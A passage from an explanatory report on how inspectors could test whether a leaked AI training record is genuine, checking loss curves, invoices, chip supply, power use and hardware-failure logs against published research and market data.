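Extending the formula that far is risky even when the text and the tokens are the same. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the usual way, searching from a grid of starting guesses and keeping the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and picked those that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the set. Depending on the set, one of these two fits predicted that reaching a given loss in that range would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the other predicted.

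These are worst cases, because the researchers deliberately looked for the extremes. Some of the spread comes from poor searching, since the usual method missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But a better search does not remove the problem. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of about 75.

*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from the open research project Marin, reports that Marin predicted the final loss of its largest model to within 0.2% from small models that had used 300 times less compute. Marin trained the small models by a fixed recipe and published the prediction before the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. This series is one of the four that Mlodozeniec and Frei analysed.

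Both results can be right because the loss changes slowly with compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 1% error in the specimen's final loss changes the inferred compute by a factor of roughly four or five. This helps a forecaster predict the loss from known compute, but makes it harder for an inspector to test the compute using the loss.

Marin's success shows how much more accurately an inspectorate could predict loss if it had the missing information. An error of 0.2% would be about 0.004 in loss at the specimen's scale, small enough to separate its predicted loss from that of the smaller, legal run. To predict loss that accurately, the inspectorate would need a series of smaller runs on the same data with the same vocabulary and settings, and usually only the accused company has those.

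### The shape of the curve

A loss curve contains thousands of values besides the final one, and their pattern depends much less on the text than the final value does. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) that the curves of differently sized models become almost identical after a simple rescaling, an agreement that physicists call a collapse. They divided the reducible loss by its final value and plotted it against x, the fraction of the run completed, rather than the number of tokens. The rescaled curve, ℓ(x), therefore always ends at 1.

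The scaling law explains why it happens. If the units are chosen so that the constants A and B disappear, the reducible loss is D^−μ + N^−ν. The derivation has four steps:

1. A developer with a fixed compute budget of 6 × N × D can spend it on a larger model or on more text. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction gains as much as it costs, which happens when μ·D^−μ = ν·N^−ν.
2. At that point the text term is r times the size term, where r = ν/μ. This ratio is the same for every model size.
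3. After a fraction x of the run, the model has read x·D tokens. The size term has not changed, but the text term is larger by a factor of x^−μ.
4. The rescaled loss is therefore (r·x^−μ·N^−ν + N^−ν) / (r·N^−ν + N^−ν). The size term N^−ν cancels, which leaves ℓ(x) = (r·x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1).

With r = 1 and μ = 0.35, a run that is a quarter complete has x^−μ = 0.25^−0.35 = 1.62 and ℓ = (1.62 + 1)/2 = 1.31. Its reducible loss should be 31% above the final value, whether the model has ten million or ten billion parameters.

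For the specimen, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants make the text term 0.77 times the size term, and the same calculation gives 1.29. The second figure depends on E. If the true E were 0.03 lower, the same curve would give 1.20, and if it were 0.03 higher, 1.49. An inspector with only one curve therefore can't calculate its reducible loss accurately enough to use 1.29 as a precise target. Several curves from one family are more useful because they share the same E, so the inspector can look for a value that makes them all agree.

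### Why a falling learning rate tightens the match

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The derivation above assumes a constant rate, but most developers lower it towards the end of a run, which makes the loss fall faster there and changes the shape of the curve. Qiu and colleagues found that curves still collapse if every model follows the same schedule relative to the length of its run, and that they collapse much more tightly than with a constant rate.

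Training software picks the starting parameters and the order of the text at random, so two runs with identical settings differ slightly. Suppose that one run's reducible loss is 2% above average shortly before the end. Its final reducible loss will probably also be about 2% above average, so dividing the earlier value by the final one removes most of the deviation. The remaining deviation comes from randomness in the steps between those two points, and each step adds less of it when the learning rate is low.

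As a result, the rescaled curves of differently sized models differed less than repeated runs of a single model did before rescaling, in some cases for the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. With a constant learning rate, the curves differed about as much as repeated runs did.

The shape of the loss curves was also a more sensitive test than the final loss. When the researchers used one learning rate for every model size instead of adjusting it, the rescaled curves no longer matched, even among small models whose final losses were nearly identical. A forger who draws several curves for one family and adds separate random noise to each would also fail to reproduce the cancellation.

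These experiments used small transformers, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, trained on tiny images or chess games. Later work has extended the result to other kinds of model. *Abra* (2026) reports the same collapse in six image generators, whose rescaled curves differed by no more than random noise after the first 15% of training.

### Three settings that fix the shape

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models with between 111 million and 3.9 billion parameters. The team, at the chip company Cerebras, changed the width, depth, learning rate and other settings together as the models grew, as developers do in practice. They found that three settings determine the shape of a curve:

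- the learning-rate schedule
- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the timescale of the optimiser

The third involves the timescale τ, which is roughly the share of the run over which adjustments to the parameters last. Their effect fades because AdamW, a widely used optimiser, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. τ equals B/(η·λ·D), where B here is the number of tokens per step, η the highest learning rate, λ the strength of the shrinking (called weight decay) and D the total number of tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, these were 19.9 million tokens, 0.00015, 0.06 and 21.9 trillion tokens, so τ was 0.10, or a tenth of the run.

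Models that share all three settings should have the same rescaled curve. More tokens per parameter make the loss fall earlier and then stay flat for longer. Bergsma and colleagues also found that their models' curves agreed best when divided by the final loss, so an inspector doesn't need to estimate E, which causes so much of the difficulty described above.

The researchers used the method to find a fault in one of their own runs, from a family of models called Celerity. The smoothed loss of the 1.8-billion-parameter model began to rise after 90% of its training. When they compared its curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model, the two had started to diverge at around 60%, where the team had restarted the run on different machines. The restart had triggered a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss. The error appeared only when each chip processed certain amounts of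 text at once. After the team fixed the code and restarted from before the divergence, the curve followed the smaller model's closely.

If a curve in an alleged record leaves the expected path, the log should show a cause at the same step, such as a restart or a change of data. If the record contains the three settings, the inspectorate can produce the expected path itself by training a small model with the same settings. The specimen has 30 tokens per parameter, so a model with 111 million parameters would need 3.3 billion tokens. That is about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which takes a single H100 less than two hours at 40% utilisation. Bergsma and colleagues have also fitted a formula to the curves of their 111-million-parameter models that closely predicted those of a 3.3-billion-parameter model. *Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes another formula, derived from optimisation theory.

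A leaked log that breaks off early can also be tested. For unfinished runs, Bergsma and colleagues chose the final loss that made the stretch between 25% and 50% of training best match the smaller model's curve. A checker can do the same with the leaked log, then see whether the rest of it follows that curve.

### Predicting a curve from its learning rates

Collapse compares models that follow one schedule. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, worked on the opposite problem, in which the model stays the same and the schedule changes. Their formula for the loss after t steps is:

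L(t) = L0 + A·(S(t) + S_W)^−α − LD(t)

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, and S_W is the sum over the warm-up, a short period at the start in which the rate rises from zero. The constants are not those of the scaling law above. Without the last term, the formula describes the smooth decline of a run with a constant learning rate. LD(t) is the additional fall in loss that comes from lowering the rate:

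LD(t) = B × the sum, over all steps k up to t, of (η_(k−1) − η_k) × [1 − (C·η_k^−γ·S_k(t) + 1)^−β]

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k, and S_k(t) is the sum of the rates from step k to step t. The first bracket is the size of the cut at step k. The second starts near zero and rises towards one, so each cut takes effect gradually. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps. The extra fall in loss grew slowly and levelled off at about 0.09. Repeated runs of one of their models with different random choices differed in loss by only about 0.001, so a checker can easily detect the effect of a cut this size.

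The researchers fitted the formula's seven constants to at most three runs, then predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules, some three times as long. For models with 25 million, 100 million and 400 million parameters, the average error was between 0.004 and 0.005. The method also worked for longer runs of a billion-parameter model. It became less accurate for long runs and high learning rates, which the researchers attributed to simplifications such as ignoring differences in the warm-up.

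The learning rates in an alleged record's configuration file or log must therefore fit the bends in its loss curve. If the file specifies a steep cut over the last fifth of the run, the loss should fall faster there, and if it specifies a constant rate, there should be no such speed-up. A forger could easily get this wrong by putting the running token count into the DeepMind scaling law and plotting the result. That formula describes the final losses of runs that had completed their schedules, so it doesn't give the right values for the middle of a run whose learning rate falls later.

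The test is stronger if the folder contains two or three runs of one model with different schedules, because the inspector can fit the formula to some runs and predict the others. With a single curve, the inspector can only check whether some choice of the seven constants fits. Luo and colleagues closely fitted the public curve of OLMo, a genuine model with 7 billion parameters, in this way. A forger's smooth curve might well pass too, because seven adjustable constants can fit many shapes.

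A loss curve that fits the stated learning-rate schedule doesn't prove that the schedule is the true one. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared billion-parameter models whose learning rates rose or fell during training with one whose rate stayed constant. The runs had matched "effective" learning rates, a corrected version of the stated rates, and their smoothed loss curves differed by only 0.002 on average.

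### Genuine runs that break the pattern

Bergsma and colleagues rescaled the published loss curves of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, and found that they had clearly different shapes instead of collapsing onto a single curve. Meta trained every size on about 2 trillion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter ranged from nearly 300 for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, to only 29 for the largest, with 70 billion. The optimiser's timescale also varied. An inspector who treated collapse as a mark of authenticity would have rejected the records of this well-known model family.

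The remedy is to calculate the settings before looking at the curves. If the settings differ between models, as they do in Llama 2, the curves should also differ in a predictable direction. Collapse is a sign of a particular way of training, which Bergsma and colleagues consider efficient, but a company may train differently.

Some genuine curves deviate even when the settings match. The larger Celerity models with 234 tokens per parameter diverged from the shared curve late in training, because their loss on the training text improved more than expected while their loss on other text did not. In the group with 20 tokens per parameter, the curves differed slightly at the start, which the researchers attribute to warm-ups taking up different shares of the runs.

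*K2-Horizon* describes four models trained on 22 trillion tokens each, the largest experiment of this kind so far, and their rescaled loss curves are nearly identical. Yet the number of tokens per parameter ranges from about 680 for the 32-billion-parameter model to about 5,800 for the smallest, far from the equal ratios that Bergsma and colleagues call for. The team had adjusted the optimiser's timescale to the ratio, which may have compensated for the difference. The report shows the agreement in a plot but doesn't quantify the remaining deviations, so small differences in shape could remain. The curves of honest model families may collapse onto one another more often than the theory implies. An inspector would then raise fewer false alarms, but would also find it harder to catch a forger who gives every model the same curve.

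For five of the six K2-Horizon models, the learning rate stayed at its peak until the end of the main training phase. Their loss curves therefore lack the final drop that many engineers would expect, and only the configuration file shows that its absence is correct.

### Testing the specimen's loss curve

The specimen's loss curve falls smoothly from beginning to end. Its final value deserves little attention. A loss of 1.8 or 1.9 would agree with published scaling-law constants, and one near 1.0 would be normal for training data like K2-Horizon's. Either could come from a run well below the treaty limit. Only an extreme value, such as a final loss of 5 for a model of this size, would count heavily against the record.

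The shape of the loss curve offers a sharper test, but the folder lacks some of the settings an inspector needs to apply it. The configuration file gives the model's size and the number of tokens, which work out to 30 tokens per parameter. It does not give the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per step or the weight decay. Training software cannot start without these settings, so an engineer with access to the real file should be able to supply them. The inspectorate should ask for them before it reveals what it will calculate, because a forger who knows the purpose can choose values that fit his curve.

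It should also ask for the logs of smaller models. Developers normally run small experiments to choose the settings for a large run, and the logs of these experiments would allow the strictest tests available. Their loss curves would have to differ or agree as their settings require, and their final losses would have to predict that of the large run, as Marin's did. A forger would have to invent logs for all the runs that satisfy every one of these relationships.

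Even then, the inspectorate should not treat a small deviation from the common curve as proof of forgery. Bergsma and colleagues tested models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and the largest model in the K2-Horizon comparison had about 36 billion. The specimen supposedly has 500 billion, and a genuine model of that size may deviate for reasons that did not appear in the smaller experiments.

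## Whether the invoices fit the run and the market

Someone has to pay for a training run, and the invoice ties the run to a supplier, a place and a date. The equations for compute, power and loss don't include any of these, so a forger who adds an invoice to the records makes new claims that an outsider can look up.

| Entry on the invoice | Compare within the folder | Compare with the outside world |
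|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Chips and hours in the log | How many chips the supplier has |
| Unit price | Other invoices from the supplier | Market price for that chip, date and contract length |
| Dates | First and last day of the log | When the chip came on the market |
| Chip type | Speed and number format in the log | Sales figures and export rules |
| Supplier | Contracts and emails | Company registers and lists of chip owners |
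| Place | Power log | Size of the site and its grid connection |
| Tax | Subtotal and total | The rate in that place on that date |
| Payment terms | Earlier and later invoices | What suppliers normally demand |

The specimen's invoice lists only the number of GPU-hours, a price and a total. A real invoice would also include dates and the supplier's name, so the inspectorate should ask its source for the complete invoice.

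### Documents that share their inputs

The specimen's invoice agrees exactly with its log, because 20,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 is $28.8 million. This is very weak evidence that the run took place, since anyone could invent the number of chips and days and copy both into the two documents. The documents would support each other only if their figures came from separate sources.

The configuration file gives the model's size and the amount of training text, which aren't on the invoice. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation and didn't use 8-bit arithmetic, the company would have paid for less than half of the computation needed to train this model.

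The repaired version lasts 66 days and costs about $63 million. If a forger extends the log but keeps the total at $28.8 million, perhaps because the inspectorate already has a bank record of that payment, the price falls to 91 cents per GPU-hour, well below what suppliers charge.

### What an hour on a chip costs

An hourly price of $2 is normal for an H100 under some contracts and on some dates. The table shows five periods from the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each range covers the middle half of prices per GPU-hour. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a commitment, while contract customers typically pay a quarter of the price in advance.

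| Period | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | None listed | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The specimen's price would fit a one-year contract from late 2024 very well. It would be slightly high for October 2025 and slightly low for April 2026. It would have been cheap in most of these periods for a customer renting the chips for only 30 days.

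The length of the rental is odder than the price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most large suppliers prefer to rent for at least a year, and that in early 2026 half of the providers surveyed couldn't supply even 64 chips of the H100's generation. A one-month rental of 20,000 H100s in March 2026 is therefore hard to believe. The invoice could instead be one monthly bill under a longer contract. A year's rental at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million, with about $88 million due in advance. In that case, there should also be a contract, a record of the advance payment and bills for the other eleven months.

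The price check is much weaker without a date and a contract length. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 per GPU-hour. At these rates and the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit in the hypothetical treaty, could cost anything from $7 million to $98 million, so an inspector can't infer the compute from the total cost alone.

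Listed prices also differ from what large customers pay. SemiAnalysis points out that buyers and suppliers negotiate most contracts privately and that posted prices often lag behind the negotiated ones. A forger who copied a cloud company's list price into an invoice for 20,000 chips would probably overstate the bill, but an inspector without access to private contracts couldn't say by how much.

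Checking an invoice for newer chips requires a more exact date, because their rental prices can change within weeks. Tunguz, an investor who follows the rental market, quotes an index in which Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour within six weeks in spring 2026. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. A forger who assumed that computing always gets cheaper would put the wrong prices on invoices from these periods.

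Owned chips have no market price per hour, so an accountant has to calculate an hourly cost. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that servers with about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation cost the Chinese developer DeepSeek $1.6 billion, or $32,000 per chip, plus $944 million to operate. Spread over four years of continuous use, the servers cost 91 cents per GPU-hour, or 61 cents if spread over six years. If the operating costs cover four years, they add 54 cents, for a total of $1.15 to $1.45. Idle time raises the cost of each useful hour.

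Whether to write off chips over four years or six is disputed, so two honest accountants could report different costs for the same run. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticised companies that chose six years, until rising chip rents in 2026 made the longer period easier to defend.

An inspector should also ask whether the accused company would have received a rental invoice at all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips. A large rental bill addressed to Meta would therefore need more explanation than one addressed to OpenAI. It could still be genuine, since even Google rents some capacity from SpaceX.

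### Several honest costs for one run

The cost of a run also depends on whether its developer counts the many smaller runs used to try out ideas beforehand. For DeepSeek-V3, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that these experiments probably took two to four times as much compute as the final run. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

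The table applies these figures to the 66-day version of the specimen run.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run on the company's own chips | $36–46 million |
| Final run on rented chips at $2 an hour | $63 million |
| Final run and earlier experiments, all rented | $190–316 million |
| Purchase of 20,000 chips with their servers | $640 million |

Salaries come on top. Interconnects puts them at more than $10 million a year for a team like DeepSeek's, which listed 139 technical authors.

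A leaked budget of $300 million and an invoice for $63 million can therefore both be genuine and describe the same model. An inspector has to find out what each document covers before treating such a gap as a contradiction. A forger can exploit this ambiguity by explaining almost any excess as research. A figure that is too low is harder to explain, because each of these totals must include at least the final run.

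### Chips and sites that have to exist

A company can't rent chips that Nvidia hasn't yet delivered. Epoch AI estimates chip sales for each quarter from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its figures for the H100 and the closely related H200 add up as follows:

| Date | Total sold | Share the specimen run would need |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 39,000 | 52% |
| Mid-2023 | 246,000 | 8% |
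| End of 2023 | 928,000 | 2% |
| End of 2024 | 3.6 million | 0.6% |

A date in early 2023 would make the specimen very suspicious, especially since chips take several months to go from sale to use. For a date from 2024 onwards, chip supply is hardly a constraint. In December 2025, even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five AI developers that Epoch AI tracks, used computing capacity equal to about 615,000 H100s, and the specimen's 20,000 chips would be about 3% of that.

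Delivery dates are more useful for checking claims about the newest hardware. A forger could remove the specimen's doubtful utilisation figure and make its 30 days physically possible by replacing the H100s with Rubin chips. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If the log dates the run to spring 2026, no customer could have had that many Rubin chips.

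Export rules can also help check an invoice's date. According to Epoch AI's account of its methods, Nvidia could legally export its China-specific chips from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025, so an invoice for such a sale in December 2023 would be suspect. But an export ban doesn't prove that a Chinese company lacked the hardware, because Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling draws on indictments and press reports of chips that reached China by other routes.

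The supplier must also be large enough. At Epoch AI's average price of $25,000 per chip, 20,000 H100s cost $500 million before servers and buildings. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Smaller cloud companies also rent out large clusters, but a supplier unknown in the industry would need to explain how it got that many chips.

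Finally, the chips need a building with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, or 28 megawatts for the specimen. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,500 watts per H100 in a worked example, including the chip's share of server and network power. Cooling and other losses bring the total to 36 to 42 megawatts. Both estimates are well above the 21 megawatts obtained by adding a 50% overhead to the chips' rated power.

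Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest site it tracks, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824. New Carlisle could power about 690,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so even allowing for error, an invoice for two million H100s at a single site would be implausible.

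This ceiling used to be lower. Epoch AI puts the largest single site at the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Cottier (2026) finds in *Largest AI Data Center* that this record has doubled every seven months. A claim of 200,000 H100s in one building would have been far above the record in summer 2024 but ordinary two years later.

A secret site might not appear on such a list. Epoch AI focuses on sites planned for at least about 100 megawatts, and most of those it tracks are in the United States. The specimen's hardware would fit in a much smaller building, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from not finding its data centre on the list.

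### Evidence from company fraud

Accountants have studied a similar problem for years. A company can invent revenue in its books more easily than it can invent shops, warehouses and employees. In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009) tested whether this difference exposes fraud. They took companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with overstating annual revenue and paired each with a competitor that had not committed fraud. For each pair, they compared growth in revenue with growth in physical measures between the year before the fraud and its first year.

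According to *Failing The Sniff Test*, a summary from Brazel's university, NC State, the researchers compared 110 pairs on staff numbers and 50 on other measures, such as floor space or retail outlets. Revenue growth differed from staff growth by about 4 percentage points at the honest companies and 20 points at the fraudulent ones. The gap remained a significant sign of fraud after the researchers accounted for other known warning signs.

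These averages don't give an error rate, because they don't show how many honest companies had a gap of 15 or 20 points, perhaps after raising prices or buying better machines. The study also chose its sample so that half the companies were fraudulent. Fraud is much rarer among companies in general, so a gap that separates the two groups well in the study could still produce mostly false alarms in practice.

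The fraudulent companies published the revealing figures in the same annual filings as the false revenue. They could have falsified both but changed only the revenue, much as the specimen's forger matched the invoice to the log but overlooked the model. The sample contains only frauds that the authorities discovered. Companies that also falsified their floor space may have escaped detection, so the study provides little evidence about careful forgers.

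Later research has used measures that the company doesn't report. In *Detecting Financial Misreporting with Real Production Activity*, Allee, Baik and Roh (2021) compared revenue growth with electricity consumption at Korean companies from 2006 to 2014. Companies whose revenue outgrew their electricity use were more likely to correct their accounts later, receive a qualified audit opinion or face enforcement action. Chiu and Teoh (2023) developed a similar test for overstated revenue, using Google searches for a company's products.

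A larger study by Brazel, Jones and Lian, described in NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, covered 429 confirmed frauds between 1994 and 2014. Auditors most often compared a company's figures with last year's or with other figures in the same accounts, but neither comparison was a good indicator of fraud. Physical measures did better, and the best indicator was revenue growth far above the industry's. This supports giving little weight to the match between the specimen's log and invoice, since both comparisons that failed used only the company's own books.

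A good indicator helps only if someone looks at it. In an experiment reported in *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures* (Brazel, Jones and Prawitt, 2014), a high risk of fraud did not by itself make auditors pay more attention to conflicting physical measures, but they reacted appropriately when prompted. The loan reviewers who overlooked most contradictions between files had the same difficulty, so an inspectorate should give its staff a written list of comparisons to make.

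The method only partly applies to a single invoice. An auditor has several years of accounts and can look at competitors, whereas an inspector may have one bill and nothing to compare it with. But revenue per square metre varies widely among honest shops, while there is a hard upper limit on how much computation a GPU-hour can deliver. A mismatch between GPU-hours and model size is therefore easier to interpret than one between revenue and floor space.

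The larger difference is that the companies in these studies had real buildings and employees, which are expensive to fake. Someone who forges a training record can make up the number of chips as easily as the price. The closest equivalent to the Korean data would be the electricity supplier's meter reading for the building named on the invoice. That reading should be about 20 gigawatt-hours for the specimen's 30 days at full power, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

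## Traces that real training runs leave in logs and plots

Large training runs rarely finish without interruptions, because chips break, programs crash, and engineers stop the run to change the software. These interruptions leave marks in the log, the loss curve and the electricity readings, so a forger has to fake those marks too. An inspector can compare the number and pattern of interruptions with those in real runs whose developers have published the details.

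### Hundreds of interruptions

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of interruptions to a large training run. Over 54 days of training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance or changes of settings, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, GPU memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches or cables caused 35. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

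One broken chip can stop thousands of others because each needs the others' results to continue. To limit the lost work, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's state. After a failure, it swaps out the faulty server, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it.

Lost time still counts towards GPU-hours. Meta reports a utilisation of 41% while the model was training on 16,000 chips, and says that useful training filled more than 90% of the time. These figures imply an average utilisation of at least 37%, close to the estimate from Meta's GPU-hours. If the specimen's run had also lost a tenth of its 30 days, its chips would have had to work at 98% of their peak for the remaining 27 days, instead of 88%.

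### How many failures to expect

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates from Meta's figures that an H100 cluster has about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. If every chip fails independently at the same rate, the count grows in proportion to the size of the cluster:

expected failures = chips × hours / 50,000

This gives one failure every three hours with 16,384 chips, one every half hour with 100,000 and one every three minutes with a million. Network links alone could cause failures this often. According to *MCCL* (2026), even if each link worked for five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would probably first fail within half an hour.

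The specimen's 14.4 million GPU-hours should have included about 288 failures, or one every two and a half hours, but none appear in its log. If failures are independent, the probability of having none is e^−288, or about 10^−125.

Real failure rates vary widely, however. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs at the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for a later run at Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster with the newer B200 chips, *OPT* (2022) covers an older Meta model, and *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of newly installed chips. The table converts their figures to a common unit, assuming eight chips per server for Meta's later run.

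| Run or cluster | Chips | Interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Expected in the specimen run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 175 in three months | 118,000 | 120 |
| Meta, later run | 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 | 170 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 125 in one month | 55,000 | 260 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 280 |
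| Korean B200 cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 | 370 |
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 | At least 105 in two months | 14,000 | 1,100 |
| Newly installed chips | 1,600 | 5.52 a day | 7,000 | 2,100 |

The definitions differ. For example, ByteDance's counts include stops to update the code, and the last row covers a whole cluster instead of a single run. But even the lowest rate implies more than a hundred interruptions.

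Some developers report far fewer failures. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports an average of four days between hardware failures and a longest unbroken session of 288 hours. At that rate, a run would still have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of going 30 days without a failure. Failure rates also change as a cluster ages. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster with thousands of chips from 2% to 0.1%.

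Job size predicts failure rates less well across different clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-chip job at Meta and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's training run, which used 16 times as many chips but failed only three times as often. (The 2.7 hours seems to include the planned stops.) Failures can also increase faster than the number of chips. Scaling up Salpekar and colleagues' rate for 32,000 chips in proportion gives a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, but they report one every 18 minutes.

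An inspector should therefore not reject a log because it has 100 failures instead of 288. A complete log with no failures, however, is grounds for suspicion. An engineer's summary of a genuine run might give only "30 days" without mentioning failures, so the inspector should ask the source for the full log before drawing a conclusion. Regulators may not always have one. Erben and colleagues suggest that for clusters of 100,000 chips, where individual logs become unwieldy, regulators could accept averages and total running time, but this would remove most of the evidence of failures.

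### What a restart leaves behind

A restart shows up in a log as a gap in the timestamps followed by repeated step numbers. Wan and colleagues counted 28 separate runs, each a restart of the same job, in ten days of training on 1,000 chips. After changing the code, engineers sometimes went back several steps on purpose to check that the new losses matched the old ones bit for bit. A forger who adds fresh random noise to the repeated steps would produce losses that don't match. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery, though, because developers have to switch off some optimisations to get identical results every time.

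Restarts also explain sudden changes in speed. ByteDance's engineers kept improving the code during the two runs in the table, and utilisation jumped each time they installed a faster version. By the end it was 1.25 times its starting level in one run and 1.58 times in the other. A months-long log with constant utilisation would be unusual for a team that works this way.

The gaps left by restarts should get longer as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting the chips to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

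An inspector can also check how often the software saved checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Epoch AI estimates the share of time lost as:

c/t + g·λ·t/2

Here c is the time to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of chips and λ the number of failures per chip per hour. The second term contains t/2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/(g·λ)). If Llama 3 takes about 2.5 seconds to save a checkpoint, its best interval is roughly four minutes, and the run then loses about 2.1% of its time. The specimen's best interval would be three and a half minutes with the same saving time.

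Many teams save less often, for example every 30 minutes. But a log of a run this size with only one checkpoint a day would make no sense. With one failure every two and a half hours on average, the run would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of reaching the next checkpoint without a failure, so it would hardly advance.

Newer software from Salpekar and colleagues divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with fewer tokens per step. In their tests with about 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Logs from such a run should show steps with fewer tokens instead of long gaps and repeated steps.

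### Uneven trouble

Real failures are more concentrated than they would be by chance. In the Korean cluster, operators repeatedly excluded servers that were broken or slow, and 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions. At Meta, 37 interruptions from calculation errors came from seven servers. A forger who knows the usual failure rate might instead scatter 288 failures at random over the run and its servers.

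Failures also cluster in time. Lablup examined 12 episodes in which software repeatedly tried to restart a job, usually every 11 minutes. The software made 73 attempts, and only a third of the episodes ended with the job running again. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B shows more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period. The restarts Meta reports imply an average of about 25 per two weeks. Such clustering makes a quiet month more likely than the formula for independent failures suggests, so 10^−125 overstates the case against the specimen.

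Hardware also fails on small clusters. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an openly documented project that trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, reports that hardware problems occurred almost every week. Its team kept four spare servers to replace faulty ones, so a genuine log that lists servers by name should show replacements after such failures.

Some faulty servers keep working but slow down the other servers. In one study that Lablup cites, this happened to 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed their completion by an average of 35%. *MCCL* reports that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. The speed column of a genuine log should therefore contain dips that last many steps, as well as random variation between steps.

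### Loss spikes

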